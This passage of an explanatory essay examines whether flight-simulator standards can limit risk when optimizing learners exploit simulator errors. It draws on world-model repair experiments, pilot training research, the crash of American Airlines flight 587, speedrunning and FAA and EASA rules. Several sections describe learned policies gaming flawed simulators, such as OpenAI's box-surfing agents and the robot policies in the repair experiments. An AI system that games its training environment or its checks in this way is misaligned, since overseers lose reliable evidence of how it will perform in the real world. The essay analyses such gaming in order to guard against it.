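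The two models also needed different numbers of rounds. Sommer and Schilling ran two rounds with each and reported whichever did better on separate validation episodes. That was the first round for LeWM (93.00%, against 92.75% after the second) and the second for PLDM (90.33%, against 83.25% after the first). One round alone may not have helped PLDM at all.

The paper reports that the false grasps became much less common with LeWM but gives no count. It also doesn't include a comparison with a model that received the same number of ordinary episodes, so some of the improvement may come from having more data of any kind. Even before the repair, the LeWM planner scored 92.7%, compared with 80.0% for the best conventional planner, so the original error was not disastrous.

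### Using the exploit to repair the model

A policy that exploits simulator errors should be an efficient way to find them, because the search happens in simulation and only its results have to run on the robot. Amigo and colleagues' training runs on the G1 task used about 4 million simulated steps, equivalent to 111 hours of robot time, while the seven rounds of repair used 4.4 hours of real data. The policy also finds the errors that matter most for training, since it visits the ones that raise its score.

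Neither repair experiment tested this efficiency against other ways of choosing data. The closest comparison is in Hansen and Wang's work, where one program sought out situations in which the model seemed likely to be wrong. With 50 episodes per task, its data led to a planning score of 0.33, better than the 0.23 from random actions but slightly below the 0.36 from human play.

Xu and colleagues compared training the model on 140 failures from a policy's ordinary runs with training it on 140 failures made by altering successful demonstrations. The model rated successes 0.124 higher than failures on average after training on the altered demonstrations, but only 0.014 higher after training on the policy's failures. This favors deliberate alterations, but the test failures came from the same kinds of alteration, which gave that method an advantage. The policy also had not been trained to exploit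 the model, so its failures may have been less informative than those of a policy that had.

A policy that exploits a learned model's errors will also leave undetected the errors that lower its score, such as a false prediction that a good grasp will fail. The real robot never tries that grasp, so no new recording corrects the mistake. Human play or random variation could still reveal it.

Each repair also requires trials on the real system, which world models are meant to reduce. Those trials were acceptable for the G1 because a policy that waits for a box to fly into its hand is fairly harmless. They would be much harder to justify for a policy that had exploited an error in a model of an aircraft's stall.

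Retraining then creates a new model with its own errors, and the next policy optimizes against that model. Amigo and colleagues report the hours of data from each round but not how many exploits remained, so their seven rounds do not show whether the exploits were running out. Sommer and Schilling say their method reduces exploitation without eliminating it, and they leave open when it recurs.

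## What pilots and players do with simulator errors

The common view is that pilots, unlike optimizing learners, mostly do not build their technique on simulator errors. Research on transfer of training, which examines how practice in one setting affects performance in another, can test this view. Transfer is positive if a habit from the first setting helps in the second and negative if it hurts.

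Ranaudo (2018), in *Simulation Can Be Habit Forming*, describes one case in which habit hurt him and one in which it helped, from a career as a NASA research pilot. After more than 1,200 hours in a supersonic jet trainer, he tried to take off in the C-47, a slow propeller transport, and swerved back and forth across the runway until his instructor took over. In December 1983, an engine on a turboprop he was flying began to surge just after takeoff, in cloud. He shut it down, climbed on the other engine and landed, as he had practiced for years in a simulator. He says he reacted automatically, and a habit learned from a simulator error would presumably be automatic too.

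In their 2012 meta-analysis of simulator motion, De Winter, Dodou and Mulder distinguish two ways to measure transfer. In a true transfer experiment, one group trains in a simulator with some feature, such as motion, another trains without it, and researchers then test both groups in the real aircraft. A quasi-transfer experiment tests them in a simulator instead, which is cheaper and safer. But it can miss a habit that works in simulators and fails in the aircraft, because the test simulator may have the same error as the training one.

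### Motion and the limits of the evidence

Much of this research concerns motion, which no training simulator reproduces correctly. If pilots came to depend on the platform's motion, training with or without it should change how well they fly later, but it seems to make little difference. *The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots* (Bürki-Cohen and Go, 2018) summarizes two earlier studies of airline pilots who already knew the airplane. With a modern visual display, platform motion had only a minimal effect on their test results and did not improve their training.

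Other studies had similar results. AVweb's *Simulator Training* cites a 1990 Navy report on five experiments, which found no significant difference in transfer between training with and without motion. It also cites a 2005 meta-analysis of seven studies, which found a slight benefit from motion of 0.16 standard deviations that was not statistically significant. With an effect of that size, a pilot who trained with motion would outperform one who trained without it about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if motion made no difference.

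These results fit the claim that pilots ignore simulator errors, but support it only weakly. Faulty motion changes what the pilot feels, but not how the simulated airplane responds to the controls. Tilting the platform instead of accelerating it doesn't make any technique work better, so there is little to exploit. People also don't always ignore artificial cues. In a 1985 Ohio State University study that AVweb also describes, people who felt motion only as changing pressure in the seat had control behavior indistinguishable from that of people whose whole bodies moved. They evidently used the seat pressure, which did them no harm because it carried the right information.

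NASA and the company Calspan ran an experiment with a Learjet whose computer makes it respond to the controls like a different airplane. According to Ranaudo, test pilots and airline pilots practiced recovering from upsets, in which an airplane pitches or banks far beyond its normal range. Half began in a ground simulator and half in the Learjet. The ground training helped pilots when they first met upsets in the air, and they did consistently better on their final flights. However, ground training alone did not bring them to a satisfactory level.

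The Learjet and the ground simulator used essentially the same flight model, so the main differences were in what pilots felt and saw. The experiment therefore shows that poor motion cues can limit what pilots learn without making the training harmful. It could not have detected a bad habit caused by an error in the flight model, because the Learjet's computer would have reproduced the error in the air.

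### Why pilots rarely find errors that pay

Airline training gives several reasons to expect that pilots rarely exploit simulator errors. One is that they get few attempts. At American Airlines in 2001, recurrent training included two four-hour simulator sessions, according to an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Pilots trained once a year until that September, and every nine months afterward. If a trick that exploits the simulator turns up by chance once in 1,000 tries, a pilot who practices an emergency 14 times has about a 1.4% chance of seeing it. By contrast, OpenAI's simulated seekers had played hundreds of millions of games by the time they were surfing on boxes.

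Pilots also know the real airplane, so a technique that works only in the simulator may feel wrong to them. This helps less with maneuvers they rarely fly. The NTSB notes that pilots learn from everyday flying how an airliner responds to the control wheel and column, but have little experience with large rudder inputs. They use the rudder mainly at low speed, to line up with the runway in a crosswind or to keep straight after an engine failure. Before the late 1990s, pilots of large airliners were generally not trained to recover from upsets and never did so in normal flying. Simulators were also least accurate in the situations where pilots had the least experience.

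Pilots want to pass simulator checks for the sake of their careers, but they also want to survive a real engine failure, and they know that a trick that works only in the simulator won't help them do that. Examiners grade the procedure as well as the outcome. If a pilot saves the simulated airplane with a bizarre combination of controls, the examiner can object, whereas a policy-gradient update would make a learner more likely to repeat that combination.

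Instructors can also point out a simulator's faults or keep trainees away from them. American's instructors did not teach full stalls because the airline's simulators could not reproduce them. A training executive at Airbus told the NTSB that simulators could have some value for upset training if they were properly tuned, the instructors properly qualified, and the exercises kept within tight limits.

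These explanations are plausible but mostly inferred from how training works. The motion studies give only indirect evidence about the role of experience with the airplane. The executive's view about instructors is an expert judgment. None of the experiments above varied the grading, the pilot's goal or the number of attempts to see whether pilots would start to exploit the simulator.

### American Airlines flight 587

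On November 12, 2001, American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, lost its tail fin shortly after takeoff from New York. The crash killed all 260 people aboard and 5 on the ground. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), the fin separated because the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs" overloaded it. The Board named two contributing factors: the design of the airplane's rudder system and elements of American's Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program, which taught pilots to recover from upsets.

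In one of the program's simulator exercises, the instructor told the crew they were taking off behind a heavy jet and warned them about wake turbulence, the swirling air a large airplane leaves behind it. The instructor then pressed a button that made the simulated airplane roll about 10 degrees one way and then past 90 degrees the other way. To make sure it rolled that far, the software disabled the wheel and pedals until the bank reached 50 degrees or 10 seconds had passed, and then restored their effect over 1.3 seconds. The pilots did not know this, and their instructors commonly told them to react quickly.

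The exercise greatly exaggerated the effect of wake turbulence on a large airliner. In reports from 1988 to 1999, pilots of large airliners who had flown into a wake usually estimated a bank of 30 degrees or less, and none estimated more than 60. The NTSB knew of no accident in which wake turbulence had caused a heavy airliner to go out of control.

The simulator also did not portray the sideslip and side loads that hard rudder use causes in a real airplane, even though the exercise encouraged pilots to use the rudder. The rudder, a hinged panel on the fin, rolls an airliner only indirectly. It first swings the nose to one side, so that the airplane moves partly sideways through the air. This sideslip then rolls the airplane. The roll lags behind the pedal and can continue in the same direction after the pilot has reversed the pedal. The sideslip also puts a large sideways load on the fin.

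The simulator's pedals also moved too far. At 240 knots, the travel limit on the real airplane should have stopped them at 7.9 degrees, but pilots in the simulator pushed them to between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees. Investigators traced the difference to the software, which modeled the rudder cables as stretching too easily.

In December 2002, NTSB investigators had six pilots take the program's ground training and fly the exercise as it was before the accident. On the first try, all six turned the wheel fully and used some rudder. They then tried four prescribed methods, ranging from partial wheel with no rudder to full wheel with full rudder. The average maximum bank was 104 to 107 degrees with every method. Yet three of the six called partial wheel with no rudder the worst, and all six doubted that it gave them enough control. Two chose full wheel with full rudder as the worst because of the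 risk of overcontrolling.

Aggressive rudder therefore gained these pilots almost nothing in the simulator, but it carried no penalty either. A learner rewarded for keeping the bank small would have had little reason to prefer it. The pilots, however, also had an instructor, who told them that a quick reaction might prevent an excessive roll and that they should use some coordinated rudder. These instructions were dangerous in combination with the missing penalty, because methods that performed almost equally well in the simulator would have put very different loads on a real fin.

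The first officer of flight 587 had simulator sessions in this program in 1997, 1998, 1999 and 2000. As the airplane climbed out behind a Japan Air Lines jet, it met that jet's wake twice. The first encounter was mild, but he moved the wheel rapidly from side to side. In the second, he used the rudder unnecessarily, then pushed the pedals back and forth for about seven seconds. The load on the fin reached about twice the limit load, the highest load engineers expect in service. Certification rules required the fin to withstand only 1.5 times the limit load.

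The NTSB found that the simulator exercise "could have caused" the first officer to have an exaggerated view of wake turbulence and to associate it with aggressive recovery techniques. The exercise could also have led him to develop control strategies that would have a surprising and confusing effect in flight. The NTSB wrote in its accident report that the exercise might have provided negative training, which leaves a person performing worse in the real task than no training would have.

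Some direct evidence points to the program's influence. A captain who flew with the first officer in 1997 recalled him responding to wake turbulence in a Boeing 727 with rapid, alternating, full rudder inputs. When the captain questioned him, he insisted that he had been taught in the program to use the rudder that way. But his first simulator session in the program was in November 1997, eight months after his classroom training, so he may have had the habit, or learned it in the classes, before he flew the exercise.

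The classroom message was mixed. A booklet said in capital letters that the rudder was the most effective roll control at high angles of attack, when the wing meets the air steeply. In a video of a class from early 1997, the instructor recommended a little rudder, smoothly applied, and warned that jamming in full rudder was how to start a spin. Another simulator exercise had pilots smoothly roll left and right in turn with the rudder alone, but none of this training taught them to push the pedals hard in alternation at 240 knots.

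The airplane's design provides another explanation. Its pedals needed the lightest force of any airliner the NTSB evaluated, and they became more sensitive as speed increased. The Board also found that pilots lacked adequate training in this, and that many wrongly believed that below a certain speed an airplane could withstand any control inputs. The Board's staff had listed the training program ahead of the rudder design among the contributing factors, but the Board reversed the order, with two members voting against the change.

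Warnings about the simulators had been available. In May 1997, a manager at American Airlines wrote that the airline was training pilots in simulators that did not accurately replicate the airplane, which was "very likely" to give them false confidence. The next month, Airbus's chief test pilot wrote that simulators were "particularly inaccurate for large sideslip angles". American added warnings about the rudder to its training video but kept the exercise. Its manager of simulation engineering later said that the maneuvers had stayed within valid simulator data.

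After the accident, American changed the exercise. The instructor no longer mentions a heavy jet, and now puts the airplane into an unusual position, freezes the simulator and discusses the situation before the pilot recovers. US regulators have since set modeling standards for simulators that airlines use to teach stalls and upsets. The NTSB suggested that a simulator without motion, or even a simple computer display, might be better for some upset training because it would be less likely to introduce incorrect information.

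The NTSB found similar shortcomings in other airlines' upset training programs. An FAA report on engine malfunctions (2009) describes a comparable risk. Most training covered a sudden and complete loss of thrust but left out the loud noises and heavy vibration that can accompany real malfunctions. According to the report, there is evidence that such unrealistic simulation can make crews more likely to respond inappropriately.

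### Emergencies that arrive on schedule

Pilots can also learn the pattern of a training session. In a 2013 study, Casner, Geven and Williams tested this with 18 active Boeing 747 pilots. All 18 responded correctly when emergencies came in the form they knew from training, but they frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in unfamiliar ways, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. The emergencies were a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff, and pilots took longer to respond when surprised, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, which covers research on startle and surprise.

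The error in this case is in when and how failures occur, though the physics may be accurate. An engine failure during takeoff is very unlikely on an ordinary flight, but a crew in a training session may know that one is coming, and even at what speed. A transition model includes the probability of such events, so a simulator that makes them predictable differs from reality even if it simulates the airplane perfectly afterward.

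The results do not show that pilots had come to rely on the schedule, because surprise may impair anyone's performance, however they trained. To separate these explanations, researchers have to give two groups different kinds of practice and then surprise both in the same way.

In an experiment at Delft University of Technology, 20 airline pilots practiced in a simulator of a light twin-propeller airplane, which was largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot flew 14 short runs, about half an hour in total, with either an engine failure or a rudder failure. Ten knew in advance what would fail and repeated nearly identical runs. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the timing of the failure, the side it affected and the wind kept changing.

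All 20 then flew a circuit they had not practiced. The right engine gradually lost power during takeoff, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. At low speed, high power on the good engine would roll the airplane more strongly than the controls could counter, so a pilot had to land with little power or keep the speed up. The two groups performed very differently:

| Measure in the surprise test | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
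|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 56% | 19% |
| Time spent using uneven throttle to help steer, after the rudder failure | 18% | 46% |

Four pilots who had practiced predictably lost control in the air. Three responded to losing roll control by adding power, which made it worse.

During practice, pilots in the same group had identified rudder failures sooner than the other group, and in the first set of runs they had done the same with engine failures. An instructor who judged the two kinds of training by how quickly pilots identified the problem would have chosen the worse one. This resembles a value inversion, although the practice and the final test measured different things.

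A pilot who already knows that the right engine will fail doesn't have to work out what is wrong, so repeating the drill teaches pilots how to respond but not how to diagnose the failure. The pilots with varied practice also said that the events in the final test were easier to understand.

The groups did about equally well in another surprise test, with a faulty airspeed indicator, so the varied group was probably not just better at handling surprises. But the experiment was small, the practice was brief, and the final test came soon afterward in the same simulator. It shows that predictable practice can leave pilots with a narrower skill, though not how long the difference lasts or how large it would be in a real airplane.

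The pilots with predictable practice completed the session's tasks without practicing a skill those tasks didn't require. Neither group was looking for a way to beat the simulator.

### People who search for errors

Video game players show that people do hunt for errors when a score rewards it. Speedrunners compete to finish a game as fast as possible, and many of their records depend on bugs. In *Super Mario 64*, the program limits how fast Mario can move forward but not how fast he can move backward. Players make repeated long jumps backward on a staircase to build up enough speed to get past barriers meant to stop anyone without enough stars. This lets them skip most of the game.

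These players know that nobody can jump backward through a real barrier, but they use the bug anyway. Their knowledge of real physics may even help them notice where the game departs from it. They also practice the same few seconds many times and share what they find, so a trick that one player discovers by accident can become a common technique. Some competitions forbid certain bugs because players would otherwise use them.

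For a speedrunner, as for the learner in Q*bert, the game is the real task. Speedrunning is therefore good evidence that people will search for errors, but it provides no evidence about whether they would trust the results in a real vehicle.

The racing driver Ross Chastain tried a video-game move in a real car. On the last lap of a NASCAR race at Martinsville, Virginia, in October 2022, he was in 10th place and one point short of qualifying for the championship race. He steered into the outside wall, kept the accelerator down and let the wall guide the car through the final two turns. He was going at least 50 miles per hour faster than the other drivers, the Sun Journal reports. He passed five cars and qualified. According to NASCAR's *Ross Chastain clinches Championship 4 berth at buzzer with video-game move* (2022), the idea came from a 2005 racing game he had played with his brother.

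Other drivers knew the trick. Joey Logano, who went on to win the championship, said "We all did it in the video game" and that he had often thought about trying it on a track but had never needed to. Many players had apparently found the same feature of the game's physics because it made them faster.

Chastain had spent much of that week practicing in modern racing simulators. He said he never tried the move there and that it never crossed his mind. As a boy he had wanted to win the game, but now he was preparing for a real race. That difference is a natural explanation for why he didn't try it. However, the simulators had also changed, and one that modeled damage from the wall might not have rewarded the move.

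The wall ride worked on the real track, but its value depended on the lap. It broke part of the car's suspension and left it without brakes, which did not matter at the finish but would probably have ended Chastain's race on any earlier lap. In a game that did not model this damage, wall riding would be the best choice on every lap, not just the last, and a learner trained there could adopt it as a general way to drive. Chastain used it once, when he had little to lose, and did not know whether it would work.

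NASCAR let the result stand. In January 2023, it announced that it would give a time penalty, under its existing rules, to any driver who used the wall the same way (NASCAR, 2023). NBC Sports quotes the rule, which covers violations that put drivers, officials or spectators at risk. The penalty removes the reward for using the wall without changing the physics.

### Four differences between pilots, players and learners

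Pilots, speedrunners and optimizing learners differ in how many attempts they get, what earns them a reward, what they know beforehand and who corrects them:

| | Airline pilot | Speedrunner | Optimizing learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | A few sessions a year | Many, with shared discoveries | Up to hundreds of millions |
| What is rewarded | Correct procedure and safe flight | A fast time in the game | Simulated return |
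| Prior knowledge | Real flying, but few upsets | Everyday physics and other games | Often none |
| Outside correction | Instructors, examiners and real flights | Rules of the competition | None until a test outside the simulator |

Speedrunners have plenty of prior knowledge and still hunt for errors, so prior knowledge cannot be what keeps pilots from doing the same. The reward seems to matter more. It gives speedrunners and learners a reason to look for errors, and a large number of trials makes the search productive. Chastain's case fits this, because he knew the trick both as a boy and as a professional but used it in simulation only when the game was the goal. But that is one driver's recollection, and speedrunners differ from pilots in all four respects at once. A stronger test would be to give pilots a simulated score to maximize, unlimited attempts and no instructor, and see whether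 they began to look for errors to exploit.

Correction from other people protects pilots only if those people are right. In American's program, the instructors passed on a false picture of wake turbulence. Real flights did not correct it either, because a crew may go years without a serious encounter. When the first officer overused the rudder in 1997, the captain told him to be less aggressive, but the first officer was still quick to use it on a later flight.

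Pilots can learn from a simulator error even when it doesn't improve their results, which makes them more vulnerable than an optimizing learner in one respect. The six pilots who flew American's exercise got no better result from heavy rudder, yet most of them settled on full wheel and partial rudder. People learn from what an instructor tells them and what a situation seems to demand, as well as from results, while an optimizing learner learns only from results.

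The evidence better supports the claim that pilots rarely search for simulator errors but can pick up the ones they encounter in training than the stronger claim that they mostly ignore errors. An airline can look for the errors its pilots will encounter by reviewing its list of exercises, as the critics of American's program did in 1997. Such a review helps much less with an optimizing learner, which may abandon the planned maneuvers if it finds that other behavior scores higher.

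## What flight simulator standards measure

In the United States, the FAA must qualify a simulator before an airline can use it in an approved training program. Qualification checks for simulator errors in two ways. Objective tests compare the simulator with recorded data, preferably from flights of the real airplane. Pilots also fly the simulator and judge whether it behaves like the airplane.

### Objective tests

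An objective test usually begins in the real airplane. A test pilot flies a set maneuver while instruments record the control inputs, the conditions and the airplane's response. Engineers then give the simulator the same weight, balance, speed and weather, apply the same inputs and plot its response against the recording. The FAA rules in Part 60 list the tests and the largest error allowed in each. These are some of them:

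| Test | How the simulator is flown | Largest error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal climb | All engines running, flaps and gear up | 3 knots; 100 feet per minute or 5% of climb rate |
| Engine failure on takeoff | Near maximum weight, up to at least 200 feet | 3 knots; 20 feet of height; 1.5° of pitch; 2° of roll; 3° of heading |
| Roll response | About a third of full wheel travel | 2° per second or 10% of roll rate |
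| Rudder response | About a quarter of full pedal travel | 2° per second or 10% of yaw rate |
| Small control inputs | Minor corrections on a landing approach | 0.15° per second or 20% of peak rate |

Where the rules give two limits joined by "or", the simulator normally has to meet only the looser one. For a normal climb at c feet per minute, the largest permitted error in the climb rate is therefore

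max(100, 0.05c).

The simulator can be off by 150 feet per minute (5%) at 3,000 feet per minute, and by 100 feet per minute (10%) at 1,000.

The same limits apply to the climb just after takeoff with one engine out, where they allow a larger percentage error because the airplane climbs more slowly. If a heavy airliner climbs at 400 feet per minute on its remaining engine, a simulator that climbs at 500 passes. The rules also require that the simulator not fall below the airplane's performance data, so they leave more room to overstate the airplane's performance than to understate it.

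Most of the other tolerances are symmetrical, but they limit only the size of the error in each test, so errors in different tests don't have to cancel out. A simulator that climbed 4% too fast in every climb test would pass them all.

Some maneuvers are too dangerous or expensive to record in flight. In those cases, the FAA accepts data from an engineering simulator that the manufacturer uses to develop the airplane and has checked against other flight tests. The tolerance is generally 40% of the usual one, so a limit of 1.5° of pitch becomes 0.6°. The training simulator and the engineering simulator run essentially the same model. Close agreement between them shows that the builder has installed the model correctly, but it is weaker evidence that the model matches the airplane.

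### How hard the tests push the controls

Most of the handling tests use inputs that an airline pilot might make on an ordinary flight. The test of small control inputs copies the corrections a pilot makes while following a radio beam down to the runway. These corrections pitch or roll the airplane at about 0.5° to 2° per second. The permitted error is 0.4° per second at a peak rate of 2° per second, and 0.15° per second at a peak rate of 0.5° per second.

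The dynamic control tests, for Level C and D simulators, check how the controls feel. Engineers move the wheel, column or pedals about 25% to 50% of full travel, let go, and record how the control settles. If it swings back and forth, the time for the first swing must be within 10% of the airplane's, the next within 20%, and the one after that within 30%.

Some tests use larger control inputs. On the ground, engineers sweep each control to its stops to compare forces and positions, but this does not test the airplane's response in flight. In the air, a steady sideslip test includes one rudder position near the maximum allowed. The list has no test of rapid, full pedal reversals, the kind of input that broke the fin of flight 587.

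Engineers also use objective tests to check the delay limits described earlier, testing pitch, roll and yaw separately. After the pilot moves the control, Levels A and B allow a delay of 300 milliseconds, while Levels C and D allow 100 or 120 milliseconds.

### What the pilot sees, hears and feels

Many of the remaining tests measure what the pilot hears, feels and sees. At Level D, cockpit sounds must generally be within 5 decibels of the airplane's in each narrow frequency band, and at least three of the strongest vibration frequencies must be within 2 hertz. The display at Levels C and D must give each pilot a view at least 176° wide and 36° high, and show details as small as a thirtieth of a degree. A simulator could pass all these tests with a poor model of how the airplane moves.

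The motion tests are less strict about matching the airplane, as expected, since the platform cannot reproduce the airplane's motion. The operator sets the tolerance for the platform's frequency response (how well it follows fast and slow movements), and the simulator's manufacturer sets the tolerance for how faithfully the whole system turns the airplane's motion into platform motion. Changes in the platform's acceleration over time have a fixed limit of 0.05 g, but that test checks whether the platform still moves as it did when it first qualified rather than how closely it matches the airplane.

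Pilots then fly the simulator through its training tasks and also evaluate its airport scenes, motion effects, sounds and instructor's station. They can notice faults that the numerical tests miss, such as a landing that feels wrong although every plotted value is within tolerance. They are much less likely to find a fault that appears only when someone flies in a way no pilot would.

### Past the stall

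Numerical tolerances stop at the stall angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air at which the wing stalls. Before the stall warning, a simulator for full stall training must match pitch, bank and angle of attack to within 2°. Between the warning and the stall, the 2° limits still apply to pitch and angle of attack, but roll and yaw rates need only the correct trend and magnitude. Beyond the stall, the simulator need only show the correct trend through the recovery.

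According to the FAA, stalled flight is unsteady and sometimes unstable, so a strict comparison with a flight recording may not test a simulator's model well. Two real stalls that begin almost identically can develop differently, and a simulator that matched one would not match the other. Test pilots also cannot safely fly at every angle of attack, so model builders may use wind tunnel data and calculation for the rest.

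Instead of meeting tolerances, the operator must submit a written statement of the data and methods behind the stall model. The model must be valid for at least 10° beyond the angle at which the pilot gets a clear signal to stop raising the nose, such as severe shaking or a nose drop that the pilot cannot readily stop. A pilot who has stalled a real airplane covered by the same type rating must also judge the simulator, although the FAA can approve an alternative if no suitable pilot is available.

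The required level of fidelity, called "exemplar", means that the simulator resembles the particular type of airplane closely enough for pilots to accomplish the training objectives. This standard is sensible for teaching stall recovery, but it defines accuracy by what a pilot needs to learn and sets no numerical limit on how far the simulated stall can differ from a real one.

### The validation envelope

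The validation envelope grades the flight model by angle of attack and sideslip angle, and has three regions:

| Region | Basis for the model | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-test validated | Agreement with flight-test data | High |
| Wind tunnel or analytical | Wind tunnel tests or other reliable predictions | Moderate |
| Extrapolated | A guess from the edge of the known data | Low |

The validated region can extend beyond the conditions in the qualification tests if engineers have fitted the model to other flight data there. In the extrapolated region, the model gives what the FAA calls a "best guess", which may continue the last trend in a straight line or hold the last known value.

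Such guesses can be badly wrong near a stall. Suppose a wing's lift coefficient, a measure of how much lift it produces, rises by 0.1 per degree of angle of attack and reaches 1.2 at 12°, where the data end. At 20°, continuing the line gives 2.0, and holding the last value gives 1.2. If the real wing stalls at 15° and its coefficient has dropped to 1.0 by 20°, both guesses are too high, and the first is double the true value.

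The confidence levels describe the kind of evidence behind the model and do not state a maximum error. The plot of angle of attack against sideslip also omits other things that affect the response, since an airplane can pass through the same point at different speeds or with its nose rising slowly or quickly. The FAA requires stall models to include the effects of high speed and of a rapidly changing angle of attack where they matter for the airplane type.

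### Upset training and the instructor's display

The envelope matters most in upset training. The FAA defines an upset as unintentionally exceeding 25° nose up, 10° nose down or 45° of bank, or flying at a speed inappropriate for the conditions. Since March 12, 2019, any simulator that airlines use for approved upset training has needed a specific qualification.

The FAA's *FSTD Evaluation and Qualification for Upset Prevention and Recovery Training (UPRT) Tasks* (2018) requires at least three maneuvers: a nose-high upset with the wings level, a nose-low upset and an upset at a high bank angle. A qualified pilot flies each recovery, and the simulator should stay in the regions of high and moderate confidence. Brief excursions into the extrapolated region may be acceptable.

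This evaluation shows that a competent recovery stays where the model has support. A trainee might recover differently, for example by pulling too hard or using too much rudder, and take the simulator somewhere the model is only a guess. The instructor therefore has a display that must show:

- where the simulated airplane is in the validation envelope, usually as a moving point on a plot of the two angles;
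- the trainee's control inputs, with a record of how they changed over time;
- airspeed, angle of attack and the load on the airplane, together with their limits.

The FAA wants these displayed together, with a clear indication when the trainee exceeds a limit, because a recovery may last only seconds. The display warns the instructor but does not have to stop the simulation, which can continue to produce plausible motion in the extrapolated region. The instructor then has to decide whether the trainee still learned the right lesson.

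If an exercise uses a system failure or a disturbance such as wake turbulence to cause an upset, the instructor's station must show how the software causes the upset and which functions it degrades. This requirement would apply to the hidden loss of control in the exercise that the first officer of flight 587 flew.

Instructors must also complete training on the data and motion limits of each simulator they use for upset training. The FAA's *Upset Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017) says that pilots have learned harmful habits because instructors did not know these limits. It also says that airlines should not grade upset recovery in proficiency checks. Pilots practice until they meet the standard, so they have no test score to raise with a trick that works only in the simulator.

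### The 2026 European framework

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781* (2026), dated April 8, 2026, is the legal basis for Europe's move to describing simulators by their features. Most of it applies from April 30, 2028, but a few provisions on helicopter ratings and instructors took effect on April 30, 2026. The accompanying technical standard, CS-FSTD Issue 1, will apply on the same date as the main regulation, according to EASA's *Update of the flight simulation training device requirements* (2026). Until then, the existing European standards stay in force, as afm.aero's *EASA introduces capability based FSTD qualification framework in 2026* notes.

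Under the new system, each device has a "capability signature" covering 14 features. Seven concern the aircraft, including its cockpit, controls, systems and handling. Four cover sound, vibration, motion and the view outside, and three cover navigation, weather and terrain. Each feature gets one of four entries: none, generic, representative or specific. Generic means the feature represents a group of similar aircraft, representative means it represents a particular type, and specific means it represents a particular variant of that type.

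The regulation gives equivalents for the older categories. These are some of the entries for airplane simulators, with a basic procedures trainer known as an FNPT II for comparison:

| Feature | FNPT II | Full flight simulator, Level C | Full flight simulator, Level D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling away from the ground | Generic | Specific | Specific |
| Sound | Generic | Representative | Specific |
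| Motion | None | Specific | Specific |
| View outside | Generic | Representative | Specific |
| Navigation | Representative | Specific | Specific |

The signature helps training organizations match devices to tasks. In an earlier proposal, EASA describes a process in which an organization identifies the features and fidelity levels a task requires, then chooses a device that has at least those levels. Practicing a checklist for an electrical failure might require accurate aircraft systems but no motion. EASA (2026) calls this "task-to-tool" method optional. Whichever method an organization follows, the regulation allows it to use a device for an exercise in type-rating training or checks only if the device is good enough for the pilot to develop or demonstrate the skill involved.

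A signature describes a simulator's features but not the regions of flight it is approved for. An older Level D simulator that meets certain conditions can receive "specific" for all 14 features without a new evaluation, yet carry a limitation that bars it from upset training. The certificate lists approval for upset training separately and shows whether the simulator is approved for full stalls or only the approach to a stall. Even with signatures, authorities will continue to run objective tests and have pilots evaluate each device.

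### What a pass certifies

Passing a flight simulator standard certifies that the simulator matched its reference data at the listed conditions, under inputs typical of pilots, and that it is suitable for specified training tasks with an instructor watching.

Simulator standards test only a sample of flight conditions. FAA rules forbid builders from exploiting this by programming a simulator's model to be correct only at the test points. If a model is based on the physics of flight and matches the aircraft at several speeds and weights, it will probably be accurate between them. But most tests use weights and balances typical of normal operation, so they provide weaker evidence of accuracy far outside it.

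The tasks a simulator can be used for depend on its level and any additional approvals. For example, pilots earn no credit for landings in a Level A simulator, and an airline can teach full stalls only in a Level C or D simulator that has qualified for them. An operator can also use an older simulator for other training without qualifying it for upsets.

Simulators must be re-evaluated periodically because their software changes and their hardware wears. The standard interval between FAA evaluations is 12 months, but the agency now allows up to 36 for simulators that perform consistently well, partly because of workload. GAO's *Flight Simulators* (2026), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, counts 1,181 simulators and 25 staff in the FAA's simulator program at the end of 2025, compared with 190 simulators and 23 staff in 1990. The number of simulators per staff member rose from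 about 8 to 47. Two of the ten operators and other simulator sponsors that GAO interviewed saw potential safety issues in the longer intervals.

Between evaluations, instructors are the people best placed to notice when a simulator behaves wrongly or a trainee flies it beyond its data.

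## Whether those standards can bound the risk for an optimizer

A bound on the risk would be a number, known before training, that limits how much real performance a team can lose by deploying the policy with the best simulated score. Flight simulator standards come close to providing one for the maneuvers on the test list. Suppose two climb procedures each reach about 3,000 feet per minute, and the simulator stays within its tolerance of 150 feet per minute on both. If it ranks them in the wrong order, a team that chooses the worse one loses at most 300 feet per minute. The loss is that large only if the simulator overstates the worse climb by the full tolerance and understates the better one by the same amount.

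An optimizing learner may abandon those maneuvers, however, and the tolerances apply to nothing else.

### The argument that they cannot

The case against the standards has four premises:

1. The objective tests cover only a sample of flight conditions.
2. That sample follows the way pilots fly.
3. Nobody knows before training which states a learner will visit.
4. A guarantee that covers every policy needs a limit on the simulator's error at every state and action.

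If all four are true, passing the tests cannot provide such a guarantee. Each of them is open to a serious objection.

A physics-based model that is right at several speeds and weights is probably right between them, and the FAA counts some conditions outside the test list as validated. Within the region that flight data cover, this largely justifies trusting the model between test points, although the rules set no numerical limit on the error there. It gives little reason to trust the model beyond that region, where the equations may no longer describe the airflow.

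The current tests resemble ordinary flying, but regulators could change them. They could add faster and larger control inputs, or test whatever a learner turns out to do. But some inputs, such as the rudder reversals on flight 587, are too dangerous for a test pilot to record. A good match on recorded maneuvers also doesn't guarantee a good match on different behavior. A test pilot flying a set maneuver is in effect following one policy, and Dann and colleagues point out that a simulator can match one policy's trajectories and still be wrong about states that policy rarely or never visits.

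The states a learner will visit are unknown until training ends, but a team can then run the finished policy in the simulator, record every state it reaches and compare those states with the flight data. This check takes little work, and it would have exposed the walking policies that strayed more than six times as far from the data as the developers' own policy. However, it may miss states the policy will reach in flight, because the real aircraft may leave the recorded path if the simulator is wrong. And a team that keeps training until some policy passes is also selecting for passing the check, so that policy may have passed partly because of the check's flaws.

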